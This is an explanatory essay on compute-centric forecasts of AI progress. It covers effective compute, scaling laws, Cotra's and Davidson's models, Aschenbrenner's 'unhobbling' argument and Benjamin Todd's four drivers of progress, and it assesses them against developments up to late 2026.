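# Aschenbrenner's "Unhobbling" and Todd's Four Drivers in Forecasts of AI Progress

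## What effective compute is and how it was used to forecast AI

Compute-centric forecasting predicts the abilities of future AI systems from the computing power that developers use to train them. The forecaster projects the amount of computing power in the largest training runs and the efficiency with which training methods use it, then multiplies the two to get effective compute. Two widely read arguments later started from effective compute and added gains that arise after the main stage of training. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), counted effective compute and added "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Benjamin Todd, who wrote "The case for AGI by 2030" in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, split progress into four drivers, one of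 which is the main stage of training.

### Pretraining and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first stage of its training and traditionally the largest. The network predicts a hidden part of a stretch of text, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained further to answer questions or work through problems.

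Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Aschenbrenner quotes estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4 (2023). Because these numbers are so far apart, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. Tenfold growth is one OOM, a hundredfold is two, and threefold is about half of one.

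Training compute matters to forecasters because of scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers observed when they trained many models of different sizes and plotted the prediction error, or loss, against the resources used. The best-known form, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, restate it, is

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss and L₀ is the part that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. The constants come from fitting the curve to real training runs. If the reducible error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.1, then ten times the compute removes about a fifth of it, and the next tenfold increase removes a fifth of what is left. The curve has held over many OOMs, but nothing guarantees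 that it will continue. It also describes only prediction error. Models with lower error tend to get better exam results and write better code, but this is a separate observation and a less precise one than the curve.

### Effective compute

Better methods reach the same loss with less compute. Effective compute puts that saving and the growth of hardware on one scale:

E = C × A

Effective compute is C × A, where C is physical training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which methods have improved since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference year. Some years later it uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and its methods need only a tenth of the compute for the same result. C has grown 100-fold and A is 10, so effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount of physical compute the developer would have needed to build the same model with the old methods.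 That is a 1,000-fold increase, or three orders of magnitude (OOMs). Two come from C and one from A, so forecasters can add the trends in OOMs. Todd puts growth in physical compute at 4x a year and in efficiency at 3x, which makes 12x, or about 1.1 OOMs a year.

C is fairly easy to estimate from chips, running time and published details, but A is harder. The basic method is to measure how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same level of performance. Few people retrain old models with new methods, so Ho and colleagues, mostly at the research group Epoch AI, estimated this statistically for language models. They collected scores on standard text-prediction tests for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then rewrote the scaling law so that each parameter and each token counts for more each year, and fitted it to the data. They estimated that better methods alone doubled effective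 compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a little under threefold growth a year.

Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000x. Physical compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period, so it accounted for about 6 of the roughly 10.3 OOMs of growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000x figure. No two models in their data showed a gain half that large, and because developers scaled up and improved their methods at the same time, it is hard to separate the effects of each. The study also covers only pretraining.

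### One multiplier for every scale

The formula's main weakness is that it uses the same value of A for training runs of every size. This assumes that a better method shifts the whole curve sideways on a graph of capability against compute. But a method could also make the curve steeper, so that its advantage grows with the size of the run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, undid its refinements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the older type of network that Transformers displaced), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying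 the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so even at one scale the gains did not multiply as the formula implies.

The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, none above about 29 million parameters. The refinements made since 2017 barely changed the slope of the Transformer's curve, but the LSTM's curve was clearly shallower. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. When the results are extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer improves efficiency by 352x. At that budget, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data contributes another 3.7x, and everything else contributes 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. The Transformer switch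 and the 2022 correction, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that total in OOMs. The estimate by Ho and colleagues, 22,000x, is 6.5 times larger. Better data might explain the difference, or many small improvements that nobody tested.

If this is right, A is a function of C. A forecaster who adds the two trends as though they were independent will then overestimate effective compute when compute growth slows, because measured efficiency growth will slow too. Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

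The largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated across about five OOMs. The two scale-dependent changes keep their majority share when the measured difference in slope moves by 25% either way, but the curve could still bend between the scale of the experiments and that of 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the case against a single multiplier as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments this small. Its alternative formula is still a helpful limiting case. In the notation used here, the formula is E = C × min(A, C), which means better algorithms count only up to the point where there is enough compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in their quality would therefore bring little until training runs grew large enough to use it.

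Later estimates of the rate of efficiency growth have mostly been higher, with very wide margins of error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed many benchmarks on one scale and found faster growth than earlier work had, though the results were broadly consistent. Anson Ho surveyed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and found estimates with error bars running from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. He also thinks scale dependence cannot fully explain the gain, because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

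### Forecasts before 2024

Forecasting AI from a trend in compute also requires an estimate of how much compute the AI will need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological "anchors" to estimate how much compute the training would require with 2020 methods. They included the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, all the computation evolution performed in producing that brain, and the size of the genome.

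The anchors that she weighted most assumed a neural network about as computationally powerful as the brain. Their formula was

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of thinking, which Cotra centred on 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and K·P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, the "horizon length", is how long the model must think before it gets feedback on its performance. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and allowed anything from one second to several years. The median requirement therefore ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, or 7.5 to 14.5 OOMs more than GPT-3 used in 2020.

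Cotra then projected spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, and worked out the probability that the available effective compute would meet the requirement by each year. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution of requirements but let AI speed up its own development. At each step, Tom Davidson's model calculates effective compute by multiplying the quality of software, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Effective compute then determines how much cognitive work AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them.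 As AI takes over that share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy, all three inputs grow faster, which raises effective compute at the next step. Crossing those four OOMs takes about 12 years in the model without automation and about 5 with it. The median date for AGI, defined here as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, moved from 2053 to 2043. Davidson attributes the shift to automation, larger projected spending and the use of huge amounts of compute to run models.

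By 2026, even 2043 looked late to many forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander traced the error mainly to one parameter, algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or 3x. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year, while they had expected 3.6x. Over five years, that amounts to 5.1 orders of magnitude instead of 2.8, and the efficiency parameter accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

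Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed even slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Alexander's explanation for her mistake is that AlexNet was an easy target and that efficiency improves faster at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same pattern in language models, which suggests that Cotra erred partly by applying a multiplier measured at small scale to enormous training runs.

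A commenter on Astral Codex Ten questioned this diagnosis, pointing out that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she changed about five inputs, and none of the changes was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. The commenter suggested that if she had started with a different efficiency figure, she might just have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom on this parameter because the AlexNet study was the only real attempt to measure it. His reply explains why her figure was low, but it doesn't show that she would have left the other inputs unchanged.

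Both forecasts dealt only crudely with what happens after pretraining. Cotra foresaw the later stages. Her example of an automated customer-service agent is a pretrained language model that is trained further on call transcripts and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people rate highly. But she included all of this training in a single compute requirement, with no separate growth rate for the later stages. Davidson folded every kind of algorithmic progress into the software multiplier and left out training data and the environments in which models practise. He treated compute spent on running models as a way to automate more work sooner. Neither forecast has a separate term for longer thinking or for tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded such gains from their efficiency estimate.

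Alexander notes that longer thinking produced a visible kink in AI progress around 2024, but judges it probably too small to matter to a forecast that spans twelve OOMs. The same gain matters far more in a forecast that covers three or four years. When effective compute grows by about one OOM a year, a technique that adds one more OOM brings the forecast forward by a year.

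## Aschenbrenner's 2024 count and the gains he called unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his forecast in June 2024, about fifteen months after GPT-4 came out. In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He uses AGI to mean a system that could do the entire job of an AI researcher or engineer. He allows that robotics and adoption in fields such as medicine might take longer. He counts how far effective compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4, projects similar growth over the next four years, and concludes that abilities will improve by about as much again. He then adds unhobbling, which he expects to turn chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

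### The count and its extra OOM

The table gives his figures in OOMs. The last column shows four years of growth at his trend rates of 0.5 OOMs a year each for compute and efficiency.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Trend rates over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 | 4 |

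Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates for past compute. For past efficiency, he starts from the trend, which would give 2 OOMs over four years. He then discounts it because GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2 and OpenAI apparently finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, so there may be only two years of better methods to count. He uses prices as a rough check. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3, and he infers from scaling laws that better algorithms supplied around half the growth in effective compute between the two. He admits that this is naive, because methods that make a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

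Aschenbrenner thinks 2 more OOMs of compute are very likely by the end of 2027, from a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He considers 3 OOMs plausible, with a cluster costing over $100 billion. His best guess for efficiency gains is 2 OOMs.

These numbers don't obviously add up to 5 OOMs. The trend rates give 4, and Aschenbrenner never explains where the fifth comes from. If efficiency grows by 2 OOMs, his best guess, compute has to grow by 3, so the 100,000x total seems to depend on the $100 billion cluster. He may have rounded up, since the middle of his compute range gives 4.5. At one OOM a year, the difference between 4 and 5 is a year of progress. It also affects the conclusion, because on trend alone the next jump would be a little smaller than even his low estimate for GPT-2 to GPT-4.

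Aschenbrenner translates OOMs into abilities by comparing models with schoolchildren. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, so he expects another jump to produce something like a PhD or better. He calls the comparison flawed but informative, and supports it with exam results. The best score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% by mid-2022, far above what professional forecasters had expected. These results are good evidence that abilities rose quickly with scale, but we can't use them to work out how many OOMs separate a high-schooler from an AI researcher.

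### Getting more out of the same model

Aschenbrenner divides algorithmic progress into two kinds. The first produces a better base model from the same compute and counts towards effective compute. The second, unhobbling, gets more out of an existing base model, often for a fraction of what pretraining cost. He asks the reader to imagine having to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, including many who could solve it on paper. Until recently, language models worked under much the same restriction.

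Aschenbrenner's examples date from mid-2024 or earlier. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses. It made models try to answer a question instead of continuing the text. When OpenAI introduced the method in its InstructGPT models, raters preferred a small model with the training to one over 100 times larger without it. He estimates that chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning step by step, was worth more than a 10x increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.

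Agent scaffolding is software around a model that organises its work. One copy of the model might draft a plan, another propose solutions and a third criticise them. GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it on a test of short programming problems. On SWE-bench, which uses real software engineering tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14% to 23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early coding agent. Aschenbrenner also gives the example of tools, such as the web browser and the ability to run code that ChatGPT had recently gained, but he gives no figure for them.

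Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and grammar materials in its context, Gemini learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online.

Results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show the gains from unhobbling most clearly. On its set of agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, reached 20%, and by mid-2024 better training, tools and scaffolding had raised the rate to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, so none of the eightfold rise came from pretraining.

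### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner expected three more changes to produce what he called a "drop-in remote worker". One was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a bright new hire five minutes into the job, who had read no company documents and met no colleagues. A very long context might give the model that missing background. Another change was computer use. A model that could operate a computer as a person does could join calls, send messages and use a company's software.

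The third change, which Aschenbrenner considered the largest, was in test-time compute, the compute a model uses while answering. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens. He converted tokens into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent human working time | Gain over 2024 |
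|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan, notice errors and try again. Based on research on a board game, he suggested that the 4 OOMs in the table might be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining.

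### Why unhobbling has no number

Aschenbrenner is inconsistent about how to count the gains from unhobbling. Early in the chapter he lists compute, efficiency and unhobbling, and says that he can trace each "in units of effective compute". Yet he leaves unhobbling off his main graph. Later he says that its gains are hard to measure on the same scale as the other two, and only that they are at least roughly similar in size. In the final sum he projects 3 to 6 OOMs "plus" a step change from chatbot to agent. Some summaries mistakenly include unhobbling in the 100,000x figure, which covers only base models.

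The categories also overlap. Aschenbrenner treats reinforcement learning as unhobbling when it teaches models to reason for longer, but he also lists it among the techniques that could keep base models improving when training data runs short. In a footnote he concedes that long-horizon work will need a new kind of training, since the internet contains few records of someone's complete reasoning over a month. At least part of this unhobbling therefore teaches models skills they did not already have.

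Critics of the essay agreed that compute can be measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), but argued that Aschenbrenner often applies the term to a blend of compute, efficiency and general capability that nobody can measure. They said this makes a story look like measured data. They accepted that chain of thought and scaffolding help, but saw no reason to think that such gains grow exponentially, as the use of OOMs implies.

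The best reply to the complaint about units is that each component has a definition, so even a rough estimate can be meaningful. Compute and efficiency are defined in the usual way, and an unhobbling gain is the increase in training compute that would have brought the same improvement. This answers the complaint for compute and efficiency, but there are few measurements of unhobbling, and Aschenbrenner says its gains are probably finite. The reply does not answer the critics' other point, that an OOM of compute need not produce a fixed amount of general ability, because only the school comparison connects compute to ability.

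### The data wall and uncertainty over OOMs

Aschenbrenner worried most that developers would run out of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, held more than 100 trillion, but removing duplicates left about 30 trillion, and much of that was spam. There was even less code. Developers can train on the same data repeatedly, but research he cites found that the benefit almost disappears after about 16 passes. Once the data ran out, more compute would do little for a base model, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

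Aschenbrenner expected the labs to find a way around the shortage of training data. He compared pretraining to skimming a dense maths textbook once at high speed, whereas a student reads slowly, tries problems, fails and tries again. Synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning might let models learn more like the student. His precedent was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned first from expert human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Go has a clear winner, but much valuable work has no such automatic check, and he doesn't dwell on this limit of the analogy.

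In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he gives so much weight to AGI arriving this decade. He used to spread his uncertainty over many years, reasoning that nobody knows what AGI requires, but he now thinks it should be spread over OOMs of effective compute. If AGI needed between 0 and 15 OOMs more than GPT-4, with every value equally likely, gaining five OOMs in four years would give a one-in-three chance of reaching it in that time. At the pace of Moore's law, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, gaining five OOMs would take more than 30 years.

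He expected the fast period to end around the early 2030s. Spending cannot keep multiplying once a cluster costs a noticeable share of GDP, chips can be specialised for AI only once, and the supply of talented researchers is limited. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could be a long way off.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast had already expressed its uncertainty as a range of FLOP, so Aschenbrenner's approach was less new than the speed at which he expected to cross that range. The approach also supports a weaker claim than his headline. In the addendum, he concludes that the single most likely year for AGI falls later this decade, and he grants that people can reasonably disagree about the median. Elsewhere in the chapter, he writes that we are "on course for AGI by 2027".

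### The forecast in late 2026

His deadline, the end of 2027, is still more than a year away. Much of the evidence on whether the forecast is on track comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who has a financial stake in it. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, invests based on these views. On 24 November 2026 he sent its investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which later leaked. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Anthropic is the fund's largest private holding, and Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

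In the letter, he puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10x a year, with hardware and algorithms contributing roughly 3x each, the same rates he used in 2024. Over four years they give about 4 OOMs, which supports the trend count and not the 100,000x. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026) describes a chart in the letter that shows computing capacity in service rising from 0.5 gigawatts in 2024 to 7.5 in 2026. That is 15x in two years, or about 0.6 OOMs a year before counting better chips. Total capacity is only a loose guide to the size of the largest training run because companies also use it to serve customers and run experiments.

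In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted in August 2025 that there had been several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, along with a large expansion of reinforcement learning. He judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but still without any very large jumps.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of unhobbling, which he did not quantify, has been more accurate than the parts he did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Agents that write software and operate computers followed. According to company figures that Aschenbrenner cites, agents at Anthropic worked 0.2 hours for each hour of a researcher's time in February 2026 and 19 hours by the end of August.

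Test-time compute now exceeds the range of his table. The largest reported runs have used over 100 billion tokens on a single mathematical proof. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, that is about 8,000 years of full-time work, and five OOMs beyond a million tokens. The comparison makes the models look better than they should, though, because his table describes one line of thought and a run of this size can be divided among many agents. In the letter he says that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents. Split equally among them, 100 billion tokens would be 10 million each, or roughly ten months of work, which is still in the last row of the table.

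Other predictions in the 2024 essay have also come true. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt that lists several, including AI spending to rival the US defence budget and models that outperform PhDs at intellectual tasks. The essay's central claim, that AI could do all the work of an AI researcher, remains open.

### Counting in years of progress

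Aschenbrenner now measures AI progress in years at the 2024 pace. He expects 2027 to bring two to six years of such progress, with a median of about three, according to 晓静's account for Tencent's technology desk, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). He argues that investors' revenue forecasts for Anthropic assume only 0.3 to 0.6 of a year. He thinks algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as they were, which makes overall progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

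Aschenbrenner's newer figures are still consistent with his old count, in which hardware and algorithms each add 0.5 OOMs in a normal year. If algorithmic progress speeds up two- to threefold and hardware progress doesn't, the total is 1.5 to 2 OOMs a year, which matches his overall figure. By the same arithmetic, making three years of progress in 2027 would require algorithms to improve at five times the normal rate, unless hardware growth accelerates too.

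His main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

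An index of this kind avoids the problem that unhobbling posed in 2024. Scores rise whether the cause is a larger base model, more reinforcement learning or better tools, so nobody has to convert one into another. But the index cannot show which of them caused a rise. To infer from faster-rising scores that algorithms are improving faster, Aschenbrenner therefore also has to assume that scores rise steadily with effective compute.

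Other forecasters have also revised their views in response to the estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the best human researchers working without AI. They rely heavily on the same METR assessment, so their agreement with Aschenbrenner is only partly independent.

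In his own schedule, Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, shortly before the deadline he set in 2024. He describes the curve behind these dates as a hypothesis, not a fit to data. He concedes that researchers who produce 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce and people still need to make some decisions. He expects these limits to slow the acceleration but not stop it.

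## Todd's four drivers and how far each could continue

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published the first version of his case nine months after Aschenbrenner's essay. He splits recent progress into pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL), test-time compute and agent scaffolding. The last three cover most of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, but Todd examines separately how each works and how long it can keep growing. In 2025 he used AGI to mean AI at human level or better on most cognitive tasks, but the October 2026 revision uses a stricter definition, a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. In both versions he sees a serious chance of AGI by 2030 and expects progress to slow soon afterwards if it hasn't arrived.

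### Pretraining

Todd starts both versions from the 12x annual growth described earlier, 4x from compute and 3x from efficiency. Five years at that rate, roughly from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2028, give

12⁵ = 4⁵ × 3⁵ = 1,024 × 243 ≈ 250,000

Todd's own figure is 300,000x, which growth at the same rate would reach about a month later. He gives the same figure for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expects a second jump of that size. The final training run would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cost around $6 billion, on a cluster costing about $60 billion.

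Todd's evidence that such a run would produce a more capable model includes scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied questions chosen to be difficult for language models. These scores rose steadily while training compute grew a thousandfold. In 2025 he thought a data shortage was the most likely obstacle, though he expected there to be enough data for a run of this size by 2028.

In the revised 80,000 Hours article, Todd reports that pretraining has been growing somewhat more slowly. He thinks pretraining still works, but newer methods gave developers a better return on their chips. As an example of it still working, he cites Anthropic's Mythos, which scored well above the trend. The leading explanation for that score is a much larger pretraining run.

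In 2025 Todd wrote that by around 2028 someone "will have trained" a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. In the revision he says only that this "will be possible". He also now expects training compute to at least triple each year, whereas his original calculation had it quadrupling. Tripling compute, combined with a 3x yearly gain from efficiency, would increase effective compute 9x a year, or about 59,000x over five years. If half of that compute goes to RL, the base model gets about 30,000x, a tenth of what he first projected.

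### Reinforcement learning

The RL Todd describes uses problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. If it is correct, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Developers repeat this over many problems. Todd says it didn't seem to work before 2023, because base models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a correct answer, which left little to reinforce.

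His main evidence is model scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and other people cannot, even with half an hour of web searching. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI then used RL to turn its GPT-4o base model into o1, which scored 70%, about as well as the PhDs.

RL also eases the shortage of training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 maths problems, keep only the solutions that pass the check, and train the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, which provides more solutions for training. Models can improve by training on earlier models' solutions because the check filters out the mistakes.

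In 2025 Todd thought RL could still grow a lot. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had spent only about $1 million of compute on RL for its R1 model, and the largest companies could afford $1 billion. To estimate how much RL could grow by the end of 2028, he multiplied a 100x to 1,000x increase in spending by 4x for better chips and 100x for better algorithms, then divided by up to 100 because larger models cost more to run. This gave a range of 400x to 400,000x. He put 40,000x with a question mark in his summary table.

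By October 2026 much of that room was gone. RL now takes most of the compute used in training, so Todd expects it to grow only in line with the total. Suppose developers shift compute from pretraining to RL, raising RL's share from 1% to 60%, while total training compute grows tenfold. RL compute then grows 600-fold. Raising the share from 60% to 100% would increase RL compute by only another 1.7x, on top of any further growth in the total.

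### Longer thinking

RL made test-time compute more useful, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can reason for longer before it goes astray. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully do the equivalent of about a minute of human thinking, and o1 about an hour. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer than normal. In 2025 Todd expected that models would soon think for a month. In the revision he estimates that the work behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was equivalent to over 1,000 years of human thought, assuming a faster pace of human thought than Aschenbrenner does.

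Developers can also use test-time compute for repeated attempts. The model tries a problem 10, 100 or 1,000 times and submits its most common answer. With enough attempts, a model that is right only 30% of the time can submit the right answer nearly every time if its wrong answers are scattered. But if it makes the same mistake 40% of the time, extra attempts make it more likely to submit that mistake.

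Todd thinks developers can also use long thinking to improve the next model. They let a model think for a long time, then train a new one to give the same answers almost immediately. The new model can then think for longer and do even better. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in essentially this way. As with RL, the process requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

The limit is cost. Todd suggests that paying 100,000 times more for an answer might buy abilities that would otherwise be two years away. Few users would pay that, but he calls even $1 million a bargain for solving a valuable engineering or scientific problem.

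### Agent scaffolding

An agent works in a loop. The model makes a plan, uses a tool to take a step, stores the result in memory and revises the plan. It continues until it reaches the goal or concludes that it can't.

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal here. Todd's example is booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 20 steps is p²⁰:

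0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%, and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

By the same formula, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, and one that is 99% reliable has an even chance of completing about 69. Making a tenth as many errors lets an agent do tasks about ten times as long. Real agents can often catch and fix mistakes, so they can do more than the formula predicts, but it explains how steady improvement can make an agent suddenly useful.

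In March 2025 Todd called agents the most uncertain of the four drivers and wrote that they "already work a bit". In the revision he says they "started to work a lot" in 2026. He expects further gains from better scaffolding and perception, stronger reasoning models, and RL on the agents' own tasks, mostly in virtual environments.

### Shared chips

The four drivers depend on one another. RL needs a base model that can already solve some problems, long thinking needs the reliability that RL brings, and agents need both. In his 2025 text, Todd cited results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software engineering test described earlier. With simple scaffolding, GPT-4 solved about 20% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50% and o3 reportedly over 70%. Most of the gain over GPT-4 came from better models inside the scaffolding.

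The drivers also compete for the same chips. Todd's 2025 table projected growth of 300,000x in pretraining, 40,000x in RL and 100,000x in thinking time on valuable tasks. No developer could achieve all three at once, and Todd noted that pretraining might fall behind if the compute went elsewhere. He considers the trend in total compute more reliable than any forecast of how companies will divide it. Total compute grows about 3x a year, because spending roughly doubles and chips get 1.6x better. Training compute grew 4x a year only because developers gave training a rising share of the total, which they cannot do indefinitely.

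### Does a new driver appear every year or two?

Todd adds that whenever one driver has seemed about to run out, another has taken over, as reasoning models did when pretraining appeared to stall in 2024. He says this has happened every one or two years, and expects at least one more new driver by 2030. He attributes this to researchers seeing returns diminish and looking for alternatives, which he says they find as long as compute and talent keep growing.

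The explanation is plausible, but the rate depends heavily on hindsight. In 2025 Todd counted learning from human feedback, chain of thought, RL for reasoning and basic scaffolding as recent arrivals. He chose these after they had worked, and he gives no test for what counts as a driver. This makes it hard to tell whether his revision, 19 months after the first version, adds a new one. It lists the same four, but under scaffolding it describes a recent kind of training that lets thousands of agents cooperate. If that training counts as a new driver, his prediction has already come true. If it doesn't, the lack of a new driver is only weak evidence against him, because events that occur at random every one to two years on average have a 20% to 45% chance of not occurring in 19 months.

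Adding a new driver to the forecast also risks counting the same gain twice, because the steady trends that Todd extrapolates already include the effects of past new drivers. Another one would help keep progress on trend, and only an unusually powerful one would be a reason to expect faster progress.

### Why growth could slow between 2028 and 2032

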